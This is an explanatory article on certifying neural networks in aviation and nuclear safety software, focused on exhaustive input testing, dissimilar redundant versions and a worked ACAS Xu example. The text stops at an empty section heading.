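# Exhaustive testing and diverse redundant versions as assurance for machine learning in safety-critical software

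## What ordinary software testing assumes, and why it does not fit learned models

Safety-critical software can kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment if it fails. It runs in aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear plants, and its developer usually has to convince a regulator that it is fit for use before it enters service. Much of the evidence comes from testing. Almost all programs have too many possible inputs to test every one, so engineers test a sample and use the program's structure to argue that the sample is enough.

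That argument is hard to apply to a learned model, which is a function whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual example is a neural network. Engineers have proposed using neural networks to spot runways in camera images, avoid collisions and control aircraft. The code that runs a network is short and has hardly any structure, and the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no person wrote.

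Two older assurance methods do not require an argument based on the software's structure. Exhaustive input testing runs the software on every input it can receive. Multiple-version dissimilar software runs several differently built programs on the same task, so that one can reveal another's errors. Aviation guidance has listed both since 1992.

### How aviation verifies ordinary software

The guidance is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the series back to 1982 and describes the 2011 edition as an update of DO-178B, the complete rewrite of 1992. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises DO-178C in its notice *AMC 20-115D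 Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which allows an applicant to use other means instead if they give equivalent software safety and the agency approves them.

How much work the developer must do depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft. A safety assessment gives each piece of software a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists the failure rates that regulators associate with the more serious categories of failure, and the number of objectives that DO-178B attached to each level.

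| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a simple calculation. Rushby supposes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ flight hours in total. He also assumes that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must be below about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

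No developer can fly a billion hours of tests, and the objectives in DO-178B do not require it. They require evidence of correctness from reviews, traceability and thorough tests, with more of each at the higher levels. Rushby calls it a conundrum that extra evidence of correctness should lead to a lower failure rate. He favours the explanation that the extra work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs.

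Engineers turn the requirements on the aircraft system into high-level software requirements, then (at Levels A to C) into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then into source code and finally into compiled code. They record the links between these steps in both directions, so they can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, the test cases for those lines and the test results, as Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). A line of code that traces back to no requirement is suspect, because it may do something nobody asked for.

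Suppose a program must warn whenever an aircraft is below 5,000 feet. It receives the altitude in whole hundreds of feet, from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possible inputs and it should warn at 0 to 49. DO-178C calls for testing boundary values and values from each "equivalence class", a set of inputs for which testing one member is as good as testing any other. *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a US Navy report on what that definition can mean, suggests that a natural way to draw the classes is to group inputs that take the same path through the program's code. An altitude warning written as a single if-statement has two paths, so inputs 30 and 80 can represent the two classes, with 49 and 50 added to catch a misplaced boundary.

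In ordinary testing, an engineer who runs a program at 30 but not at 37 assumes that it also works at 37, because the same instructions handle both values and a programmer wrote those instructions to do one thing. This assumption can be wrong even for ordinary code, since an arithmetic overflow can corrupt the result for one value but not for its neighbour on the same path. But it is reasonable, and a reviewer can check it by reading the code.

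Structural coverage analysis then measures which parts of the code are exercised by the tests derived from the requirements. Levels A, B and C call for statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once. Levels A and B add decision coverage, in which every decision evaluates to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody intended. Rushby notes that the coverage figure is also evidence about the requirements, because tests derived from them can reach high MC/DC coverage only if the requirements are roughly as detailed as the branches of the code.

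The approach has a good record. Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) looked for alternatives to DO-178B in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a review for the FAA, and found none that could replace it. They judged avionics software to be expensive but relatively free from errors.

### What changes when the program is a network

Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to give the altitude warning, a task simple enough not to need one. The engineer collects altitudes, labels each one "warn" or "do not warn", and lets a training algorithm adjust the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The high-level requirement is still written in words, but the labelled examples replace the text that would explain how to get from an altitude to a warning. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino,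 Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines labelled data as correct examples of the function that the model is to infer. The dataset therefore serves as a requirement. A runway detector has to be specified this way because no one can write down in pixels what a runway looks like.

Traceability fails at the same point. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues say in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them. But an engineer cannot name the requirement that a given weight implements. Durand and colleagues conclude that tracing a parameter would require mapping the training data to the requirements.

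Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that a Level D network with frozen weights can meet the existing standards. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, the design from which a programmer writes the code. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so the missing trace does not prevent compliance. From Level C upwards, however, the developer has to trace and verify low-level requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues regard the traceability objectives as unachievable for a learned model.

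They also consider loading the weights as a parameter data item, which is DO-178C's term for a file, such as a configuration table, that changes what software does without changing its code. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file produces. They think this is practical for small, simple parameter sets but impossible for large networks. A network with few enough possible inputs seems to be an exception, because the developer could verify all its behaviour directly by running it on every input.

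Coverage fails more quietly, because the developer can achieve it and learn almost nothing. The code for a simple network looks like this whatever the network does:

```
for each neuron:
    total = bias
    for each input to the neuron:
        total = total + weight * input
    output = max(0, total)
```

Let the altitude *x*, in hundreds of feet, feed four neurons, and let a fifth combine them into a score:

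```
a = max(0, 50 - x)
b = max(0, x - 69)
c = max(0, x - 70)
d = max(0, x - 71)
score = max(0, a + b - 2c + d)
warn if score > 0
```

At *x* = 40, neuron *a* gives 10, the next three give 0, the score is 10 and the network correctly warns. This one test runs every statement, so it achieves full statement coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier research on neural networks in which a single randomly picked input also reached 100% code coverage. In a second test at *x* = 80, the score is 11 − 20 + 9 = 0 and the network correctly gives no warning. Every decision has now been both true and false, and since each contains a single condition, MC/DC is complete as well. Tests at the boundary values 49 and 50 pass, and so do tests at 0 and 100.

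At *x* = 70 the score is 1, and the network gives a false warning at 7,000 feet. The weights are artificial, but one wrong label in the training data could cause the same kind of spike in a larger network.

Cantone's criterion does not help if the processor computes the maximum in one instruction. The only branch that still depends on the altitude is then the last line, which compares the score with zero, so the altitudes fall into two classes, those at which the network warns and those at which it does not. The faulty 70 falls in the same class as 0 to 49, so the correct warning at 40 would count as a test of 70. An engineer could instead group the altitudes by which of the first four neurons are active. That gives five groups, with 70 in a group of its own, so one test per group would find the fault. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes tools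 that similarly measure coverage by neuron rather than by line, and such tools do find errors. But they do not restore the old argument, because a network of 300 neurons allows up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰, and two inputs with the same pattern can still fall on different sides of the warning threshold.

A more serious problem is that a correct output at 69 is weak evidence that the output at 70 will be correct. Durand and his co-authors count this local instability, in which a small change to the input produces a large change in the output, among the major failure modes of learned models. Berthier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that assigns different labels to two pictures that differ in a few pixels or in brightness. Ordinary programs also have sudden jumps, but a programmer usually wrote each one as a branch that a reviewer can read and a coverage tool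 can count. A network's jumps result from its weights, so there is usually no such branch to read or count.

Proof is another alternative to sampling, but it is practical only for small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and others proved exact safety properties of a neural network for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision-avoidance system. It puts the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons, because the problem is NP-complete and every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

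### The two alternative methods in DO-178C

Section 12.3 of DO-178C, "Alternative Methods", allows other kinds of evidence. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists "Exhaustive Input Testing" as 12.3.1 and "Considerations for Multiple-Version Dissimilar Software Verification" as 12.3.2. Each moved up one place because formal methods, previously first on the list, got a separate supplement. Both entries are otherwise almost unchanged from DO-178B, so neither is a response to machine learning. A developer who wants to use either method must get the certification authority's agreement case by case.

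The input space of a program is the set of all inputs it can receive in operation. For the altitude warning, it has 101 members. Exhaustive input testing runs the software on every member and checks every output. Because no input is left untested, the sampling problem disappears, and it no longer matters whether the code has any structure. Testing the altitude warning this way finds the false warning at 7,000 feet in at most 101 runs. This is about as close as testing can come to Rushby's idea of perfection, at least for software whose output depends only on its current input.

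Checking the outputs requires an oracle, a source of correct outputs to compare them with. For the altitude warning, the rule "*x* is less than 50" is enough. A runway detector has no such rule, only the labels that people gave to a finite set of pictures, and nobody can label every picture a camera might take. Exhaustive testing therefore works only for functions whose inputs an engineer can list, run and check in full, which excludes most functions.

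Developers use dissimilar software because they expect some errors to survive testing and want the system to tolerate them. They build several versions, which are separate implementations of the same requirement. To make the versions dissimilar, they deliberately vary the design, the data, the tools or the people. A channel is a version together with the sensors and hardware it uses. A voter is a component that selects one output from several versions, usually by majority.

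Three altitude networks, each trained on its own separately labelled data, can all be faulty and still be right by majority vote. If one gives the false warning at 7,000 feet, another misses a warning at 1,200 feet, and the third gives a false warning at 8,800 feet, the majority is right at all 101 altitudes, and no engineer had to find the faults first. But if two of the three training sets contain the same wrong label at 7,000 feet, the two networks trained on them both warn there and outvote the correct one, and the crew gets a false warning. This is a coincident failure, which means that two or more versions fail on the same input, whatever the reason. The value of majority voting depends on how rare coincident failures are, and building the versions separately does not by itself make them rare. Regulators are therefore careful about how much credit they give for using multiple versions.

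Neither method corrects a wrong requirement. Suppose the warning should come below 6,000 feet, but the requirement was written as 5,000. All 101 tests can still pass, because the oracle contains the same mistake, and three versions that implement the requirement perfectly will all give no warning at 5,500 feet. Aviation software typically goes wrong this way. Heimdahl and colleagues report Rushby's observation, made at a NASA workshop in 2013, that every commercial avionics software incident reported up to then came from integration problems caused by incorrect component requirements. The components worked as specified, but their specifications did not fit the system around them. Heimdahl and colleagues add that testing and formal methods are useful mainly for showing that code is consistent with its requirements.

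Wrong requirements are harder to guard against in a learned model, because part of the requirement is a dataset that nobody reads line by line. A wrong label in that dataset amounts to a wrong requirement. If the engineer trains the network on those labels and also uses them as the test oracle, an output that matches a wrong label will pass even a complete test.

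## Deciding whether every input can be tested

The altitude warning has 101 possible inputs, so testing them all is clearly practical. For most functions, a developer needs a short calculation to find out whether this is possible. The developer should do it before training a model, because the answer depends mainly on how many sensors the model reads, at what resolution, and how much information it stores from earlier inputs.

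### Counting the inputs

The calculation has five steps:

1. List everything that can change the output. Sensor readings and switches are obvious. Mode flags, configuration values, the clock and "sensor failed" codes are easier to forget.
2. Count the values that each input can take, which is its range divided by its resolution, plus one. For the altitude warning, this is 10,000 ÷ 100 + 1, or 101. An input that arrives as an *n*-bit number can take up to 2ⁿ values.
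3. Multiply the counts together.
4. Multiply by the number of states that the program's memory can be in. If the program instead receives a record of past readings, count each past reading as another input.
5. Divide by the number of tests per second.

Suppose a controller with no memory sets a fuel valve from temperature, pressure and shaft speed, each read as a 12-bit number. Each reading has 4,096 possible values, so there are 4,096³ (2³⁶) possible inputs, or about 69 billion. Testing them all at one million tests a second would take about 19 hours. The real rate depends on the network and the hardware, but one million is accurate enough for judging whether a complete test is feasible.

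| What the model receives | Possible inputs | Time at one million a second |
|---|---|---|
| Three 12-bit sensors | 2³⁶, about 7 × 10¹⁰ | 19 hours |
| Four 12-bit sensors | 2⁴⁸, about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years |
| One 32-bit floating-point number | 2³², about 4 × 10⁹ | 72 minutes |
| Two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 2⁶⁴, about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| Black-and-white image, 28 × 28 pixels | 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶ | about 10²²² years |
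| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ | about 10³⁶²⁴⁹⁴ years |

Each extra bit doubles the time, so adding a fourth sensor increases it from 19 hours to nine years. A thousand computers would finish the four-sensor test in just over three days, but they would still need 585 years for two floating-point numbers. In a month they could test about 2⁵¹ inputs, which is probably more than most projects could afford. Images have far too many possible inputs for this. The largest square black-and-white image that a single computer could test completely in 19 hours is six pixels by six.

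The count should include only values that can reach the model, which may be far fewer than the variable can hold. A 12-bit reading stored as a 32-bit floating-point number still has only 4,096 possible values. But code between the sensor and the model can add more. A filter that averages the last ten readings can produce 40,951 different values, because the sum of ten readings can be any whole number from 0 to 40,950.

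Restricting the range of a floating-point input eliminates fewer values than one might expect. About a quarter of all 32-bit patterns represent numbers between 0 and 1, because the format's values are densest near zero. Testing every combination of two inputs in that range would still take about 36,000 years.

The calculation also depends on the list in step 1 being complete. If the valve controller reads a maintenance switch that nobody listed, the 19-hour test covers only half of the input space. *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* (Muhlheim and Wood, 2016), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory review for the US nuclear regulator, warns that even a test programme with 100% coverage may not be exhaustive for real-world conditions.

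### Memory and history

Many control functions depend on what happened a moment ago, so a common design gives the model its last few sets of readings along with the current one. If the valve controller receives five sets of three readings, its input has 5 × 36 = 180 bits, and the number of possible inputs grows from 2³⁶ to 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴. Testing every input would take about 5 × 10⁴⁰ years.

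A program with memory can need far fewer tests than this if it stores only a small, well-defined state. Suppose the altitude warning comes on below 5,000 feet and, to avoid flickering, stays on until the aircraft reaches 5,200 feet. The program only needs to remember whether the warning is already on. There are 101 altitudes and two states, so 202 tests are enough, provided each test checks both the output and the state that the program moves to.

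Those 202 tests cover flights of any length. At each moment, the program is in one of the two states and receives one of the 101 altitudes, and the developer has tested that pair. If every step is right, a sequence of steps is right too. A network that instead received the last five altitudes would have 101⁵ possible inputs, about 10.5 billion, and testing them all would take nearly three hours.

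A recurrent neural network, which passes a set of internal numbers from each step to the next, loses this advantage. Sixteen such numbers at 32 bits each allow 2⁵¹² states, or about 10¹⁵⁴. The network may reach only a small fraction of these states, but a developer usually has no way to list them. The developer also can't check whether the next state is correct, because the requirements specify when the altitude warning should be on but not what the network's internal numbers should be.

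### What counts as exhaustive for a regulator

DO-178C allows exhaustive input testing when a software component is simple and isolated enough for the developer to bound its inputs and outputs. The developer must define the complete set of valid inputs and outputs, confirm by analysis that the inputs are isolated, justify the test cases and procedures, and provide the tests and their results.

The first three steps of the calculation bound the inputs. Isolation means that nothing outside the list of inputs can affect the result. If another program on the same processor can overwrite the valve controller's memory, that program's behaviour is in effect another input, and the count of 2³⁶ is wrong.

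The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a more detailed criterion in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (revision 9, 2024), which guides the agency's reviewers when they assess digital control and protection systems. The guidance covers common-cause failure, in which several versions or channels fail together because of a shared cause. A nuclear plant may run the same protection software in several redundant channels, so one hidden defect could disable them all. If an applicant's testing meets the criterion, the reviewer can eliminate that failure from further consideration.

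The testing has to cover every mode of operation and include:

- every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of inputs, apart from unused inputs that the system can force to a defined safe state
- for analogue inputs, every combination over the whole operating range, plus defined conditions above and below it
- every executable path through the logic
- every transition between modes
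- a check of every output in every case against test cases set in advance.

The applicant must also test a system that accurately represents the one to be installed, and the results must account for spurious operation, in which the system acts when it should not. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked the NRC whether an applicant must meet every item in lists like this one. NRC staff answered in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* that every item applies unless the guidance notes otherwise. An applicant may propose another approach but must explain how it satisfies the regulations.

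For a small network without memory, such as the altitude network, a couple of tests can meet the path requirement, and most of the effort goes into covering every combination. The test system must also be representative, so a developer who wants to run the tests on a fast server would need to show that the server and the installed processor give identical outputs. Otherwise the tests have to run on the installed type of hardware, perhaps at thousands of tests a second instead of a million. At a thousand a second, the 19-hour test would take just over two years.

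According to NRC guidance, digital control systems cannot be fully tested, except for a few relatively simple designs. Still, when the agency issued the previous revision of the guidance, its staff agreed with a commenter that testability and sufficient diversity were the only two approved design attributes for eliminating a common-cause failure, according to the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*.

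People have used the term "100% testing" loosely in earlier applications. Muhlheim and Wood describe two cases in which the NRC accepted test evidence. In the first, the applicant committed to "100 percent combinatorial testing" of a module in the control system of the US EPR, a reactor design. The NRC staff did not require an analysis of how the plant would respond if a software fault disabled all modules of that type. In the second, Westinghouse built a custom chip from blocks of logic. It tested the blocks separately, tested again as it added each one, and then applied 225,000 test patterns to the finished chip, covering all of its functions and 99.8% of its circuit nodes. The staff accepted this as validation under the quality rules, although covering every function is much weaker than covering every input.

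Even the term "combinatorial" is ambiguous. Muhlheim and Wood use it for testing that covers pairs of combinations at least once. For the valve controller, about 17 million tests can cover every pair of readings from any two sensors. These tests take 17 seconds, compared with 19 hours for testing every input, but they leave 4,095 of every 4,096 possible inputs untested. They would probably miss a fault that occurs only with particular values of all three readings. Pairwise testing therefore does not meet the current NRC wording, "every possible combination of inputs".

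### The dispute over analogue inputs

An analogue sensor's signal, such as a voltage, can take any value in a continuous range, so it is unclear how anyone could test "every combination".

Ken Scarola, an engineer, made this objection in his comments on a draft of the eighth revision (Nuclear Automation Engineering, 2020). He pointed out that an analogue input has infinitely many test points over its range and can make infinitely many upward and downward transitions from any steady value. He accepted that a finite number of tests could support a qualitative assessment of less important systems, but argued that no finite number could support the deterministic assessment required for the most important ones.

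The NRC staff's published replies do not address Scarola's point. He was commenting on a draft from May, after the formal comment period had closed on 16 March 2020 (NRC, 2021). The staff's analysis of the eight formal letters includes two others from him, but neither raises this point. The NRC kept the requirement, and the current revision still calls for testing every combination over the entire operating range.

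Scarola's objection holds for the voltage but not for the software, because a converter first turns the voltage into one of a fixed number of codes. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 codes, which gives 4,096², or about 17 million, possible transitions from one reading to the next. A developer can therefore test the software on every code it can receive, including those outside the normal operating range.

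Exhaustive testing of the software does not show whether the converter is noisy, badly calibrated or slow to respond, so the developer has to qualify the converter as hardware. The NRC also might not treat a test of every code as a test of the entire range. The guidance does not settle the point, and reviewers are expected to judge testing methods case by case, so an applicant should raise the question early.

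### Making the input space smaller

If the number of possible inputs is too high to test, the developer can often redesign the function to reduce it. The reduction is legitimate when the installed software enforces it, so that inputs left out of the test can never reach the model. If the developer reduces only the test, the model can still receive untested inputs.

Input quantisation rounds each input to one of a finite set of values before it reaches the model. Rounding four 12-bit readings to 8 bits each shrinks the input space from 2⁴⁸ to 2³² and cuts the testing time from nine years to 72 minutes.

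Rounding inputs reduces the number of cases to test, but it also loses precision. If the software rounds altitude to the nearest 40 feet, there are only 251 values between 0 and 10,000, and every altitude from about 4,980 to 5,020 feet reaches the model as 5,000. The warning should be on below 5,000 feet and off above it, so no single output is right for all of these altitudes. The requirement therefore has to allow an error of 20 feet either way. More generally, the oracle should check that each output is acceptable for every real value that rounds to the tested input, because checking only the rounded value would miss this error.

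Exhaustive testing is faster when the model has fewer inputs. An input that does not affect the correct answer should not reach the model. Removing a 12-bit input divides the number of test cases by 4,096. Combining correlated inputs can shorten the test by a similar factor. For example, two altimeters that measure the same altitude contribute 24 bits between them. A few lines of ordinary code, which the developer can verify in the usual way, can compare the two readings, raise an alarm if they disagree and pass a single 12-bit reading to the model.

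A broken sensor can report combinations that should never occur, such as a high airspeed with the wheels on the ground. The developer may leave these combinations out of the tests if a guard in front of the model detects them and substitutes a safe output, but must then verify the guard. The NRC's exemption for unused inputs is similar. It applies only if the system can force those inputs to a defined safe state.

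Splitting a function into smaller ones can reduce the number of runs needed for exhaustive testing. Suppose a function uses four 12-bit sensors. The developer might train one network on the first two sensors and another on the other two, each producing an 8-bit estimate, and a third to combine the estimates. Testing every input to all three networks takes 2²⁴ + 2²⁴ + 2¹⁶ runs, or about 34 million. At a million runs per second, this takes 34 seconds, compared with nine years for a single network that reads all four sensors.

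Muhlheim and Wood list as an open question whether the older NRC guidance allows developers to fully test modules separately and then combine them. Logically, this can work only if each network has its own requirement, so that an oracle can check the intermediate estimates, and those requirements together imply the requirement for the whole function. If the right valve position depends on a subtle interaction among all four readings, two 8-bit estimates may not carry enough information to determine it, and the combined function could be wrong despite three perfect test results.

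The developer can often reduce the memory a model needs by replacing its record of past readings with a summary. Instead of five sets of readings, the valve controller could receive three current readings at 8 bits each and three rates of change at 4 bits each. That makes 36 bits, so the test takes 19 hours again. Ordinary code calculates the rates of change, and the developer verifies that code with ordinary methods. The model then has no memory, so the order of its inputs doesn't affect its output. But the NRC's requirement to test every sequence still applies to the whole system, including the code that calculates the rates.

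All four methods require the designer to give something up, which may make the model perform worse. A developer can measure the loss in performance on ordinary test data. Whether a complete test is worth that loss depends on the function, and it seems most likely to be worthwhile where the requirement already tolerates coarse outputs.

### Shortcuts that leave inputs untested

Testing a model on its whole dataset, however large, is exhaustive only if the dataset contains every input that the model can receive. Suppose the valve controller's developer records one set of readings per second for a year of operation. Even if all of the roughly 32 million records were different, they would cover less than 0.05% of the 69 billion possible inputs. They would also include few or no emergencies, when the controller matters most.

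Another shortcut is to test on a grid and assume that the model behaves smoothly between the tested points, but this can miss faults. For example, the five-neuron altitude network gives a false warning at 7,000 feet. A test at every fourth altitude misses this fault because it checks 6,800 and 7,200 feet, where the network is correct, and nothing in between.

The assumption is justified if the developer can prove a limit on how fast the output changes. Let *L* be the most that a model's score can change per unit of input, and let *s* be the spacing of the grid. Every input is within *s*/2 of a tested one, so their scores can differ by at most *L* × *s*/2. In the altitude network, *L* is 1 and testing every fourth altitude makes *s* 4, so an untested score can differ by up to 2 from the nearest tested score. At 6,800 feet the score is exactly 0, the warning threshold, so the proof cannot rule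 out a false warning nearby. It could rule one out if the tested scores were at least 2 below the threshold.

For large networks, the provable value of *L* is often so high that the grid has to be nearly as fine as the full input space. Without a proven value of *L*, testing on a grid is no more exhaustive than testing any other sample of inputs.

### Which functions qualify

The total number of input bits gives a quick first estimate of whether every input can be tested. At a million tests a second, one computer can test every combination of about 41 bits in a month, and a thousand computers can do the same for about 51. Above that, the developer has to shrink the input space or use another method. The table applies this estimate to some typical functions, with illustrative inputs.

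| Function | Example of its inputs | Possible inputs | Can every input be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller | Three 12-bit sensors, no memory | 2³⁶ | Yes, in about a day |
| Replacement for a lookup table | The entries of the table | Often thousands to billions | Yes, if the model receives only those entries |
| Sensor fusion | Six 12-bit sensors, no memory | 2⁷² | Not directly, since it would take 150 million years; perhaps after a redesign |
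| Vision | One 224 × 224 colour image | About 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ | No |
| Language | 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 | About 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | No |

A network that replaces a lookup table is an attractive candidate for exhaustive testing because the table already supplies the correct outputs. The networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system are the best-known example. But many programs interpolate between table entries. If the network has to do the same, it will receive inputs that are not in the table, and the developer has to count those as well.

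Redesign matters most for sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Rounding all six readings to 8 bits reduces the input space to 2⁴⁸ inputs, which a thousand computers could test in just over three days. Splitting the function into two groups of three sensors would leave 2²⁴ inputs per group, which one computer could test in 17 seconds. Including five steps of history would undo most of this reduction, because even the rounded readings would then take up 240 bits.

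Shrinking the input enough to test every case is not practical for vision or language. If photographs were reduced to 36 black-and-white pixels, every possible image could be tested, but a runway would be unrecognisable. A language model whose input was limited to ten words or word fragments would still have about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs.

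## Running an exhaustive test on a small neural network

Once a second, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system on an unmanned aircraft takes in the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. It then outputs one of five advisories: weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

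The developers of ACAS Xu used a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, rather than written rules, to choose advisories. A computer used the model to score every advisory at every point on a grid of possible situations. The system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and picks the advisory with the best score. The table takes up about two gigabytes, which is too much for many flight computers, so Julian and others trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the scores. The networks need only 2.4 MB, as Jia and Rinard recount in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021).

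Besides comparing the networks' outputs with the table, a developer can check them against written requirements. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and others published ten safety properties for the networks. One is that the network should output a "strong right" advisory when a nearby intruder is approaching from the left. They noted that earlier certification work included "exhaustively testing" the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that this could not prove the networks free of faults.

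### Rounding the inputs and running them all

Each of the original networks reads five 32-bit floating-point numbers, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Jia and Rinard reduce this number with input quantisation. They put a rounding layer in front of the network, so that if *f* is the network and *q* is the rounding, the installed function is

f^q(x) = f(q(x))

For an input whose allowed values start at *b* and are *s* apart, the rounding is

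q(x) = b + s × round((x − b) / s)

Suppose the allowed speeds are 50, 100, 150 and 200 feet per second and the measured speed is 130. Then (130 − 50) / 50 is 1.6, which rounds to 2, and the network receives 50 + 50 × 2 = 150. The allowed distances are unevenly spaced, so the layer finds the nearest one in a small list.

| Input | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 32, from 0 to 56,000 feet |
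| Direction of the intruder | 41, every 9 degrees |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own | 41, every 9 degrees |
| Own speed | 4 |
| Speed of the intruder | 4 |

This gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. These are the points in the table, so rounding leaves the network's output unchanged at every table entry. An engineer can therefore add the rounding layer to a trained network.

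Two further inputs, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which network runs. Jia and Rinard worked with one combination, five seconds and "weak right". They could not test the original networks against their training data, because the developers said they could not share it for regulatory reasons. Instead, Jia and Rinard trained two networks of their own on a table generated with HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system that they modified to include the speeds.

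The test runs the network on each of the 860,672 inputs and records the five scores. A program then checks every property against the recorded outputs, so each additional property adds hardly any time. Jia and Rinard ran the test on one core of a workstation processor. For comparison, they checked one of the Katz properties with ReluVal, a verifier that calculates bounds on a network's output over ranges of inputs.

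| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
| All 860,672 inputs | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |
| One property, by listing inputs | 0.002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| The same property, with ReluVal | 0.622 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |

The large network ran at almost exactly a million tests a second. At that rate, testing a full set of 35 networks of that size, one for each combination of the seven times and five previous advisories in the table, would take about 30 seconds.

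The comparison with ReluVal is a little unfair because ReluVal solved a harder problem. It checked the unrounded network over a continuous range of inputs, while Jia and Rinard added a rounding layer so that there was less to check. But a developer who is free to add such a layer gets the same advantage, and the layer slowed the network by only about 2%.

The time needed to list all inputs also grows much more slowly with network size than ReluVal's time does. The large network has nearly six times as many weights as the small one. Listing all its inputs took about twice as long as for the small network, while ReluVal took 275 times as long. Listing inputs doesn't depend on the network's internal design, because it only requires running the network.

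### Deciding which outputs are wrong

The large network agrees with the table on 98.54% of entries, which leaves about 12,600 where the advisory differs. The small network differs at about 26,900. Unlike an ordinary accuracy test, which would report only the percentage, an exhaustive test lists every disagreement. Someone then has to decide what to do about each one.

Some disagreements will be harmless. If the intruder is dead ahead, turning left and turning right may have nearly equal scores, and the network may have chosen the other one. A disagreement is much more serious if the table gives "strong left" and the network gives "clear of conflict" or a turn towards the intruder. At ten minutes each, reviewing 12,600 cases would take about 2,100 hours, so the developer needs a rule, such as accepting the network's advisory if its score in the table is within a set margin of the best score.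 That margin then becomes a safety requirement that the developer has to justify.

The overall percentage can also hide where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the original networks with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time where it calls for a turn. Part of the gap may come from differences between versions of the system, since these tables use ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation and the original networks use nine. Even so, a developer should report agreement separately for the situations that need a turn.

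These tests use the table as the oracle, so they can show whether the network reproduces the table but not whether the table is right. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Katz properties on the tables, and four failed for at least one of the five tables. Katz and others had verified some of these properties on a subset of the networks. A network can therefore satisfy a property that its table violates, and a developer who "corrects" the network to match the table would introduce a violation. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the properties should be treated as correct.

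An oracle can also come from the physics of flight. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) built one for the airliner version, which tells pilots to climb or descend. For each advisory, they worked out a "safe region", the set of intruder positions from which no near collision can occur if the pilot follows the advisory. They proved the regions correct with a theorem prover. They could then check a table entry with a short calculation instead of simulating the rest of the flight.

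They ran this check on all 648,591,384,375 points in a development version of the table. With a three-second delay in the pilot's response, the advisory at 97.7% of the points was either safe or had no safe alternative. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the advisory was not provably safe although a safe one was available. In one case, two aircraft were due to cross safely until a "do not climb" advisory put them on a collision course. The designers traced this largely to inaccurate timing estimates and began to improve them.

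Many of the 15 billion points may be false alarms, because the calculation assumes that both aircraft fly in straight lines and that the pilot follows the same advisory indefinitely. The real system can strengthen or reverse an advisory a second later. Still, this oracle found errors that comparing a network with the table could not find, because the errors were in the table itself. A developer of a table-based network would benefit from using both the oracle and the table comparison.

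The written properties can also contain mistakes. Jia and Rinard's paper defines its test property as requiring a "strong left" advisory, but its description of the check gives the required advisory as "weak right".

### Testing the software that will fly

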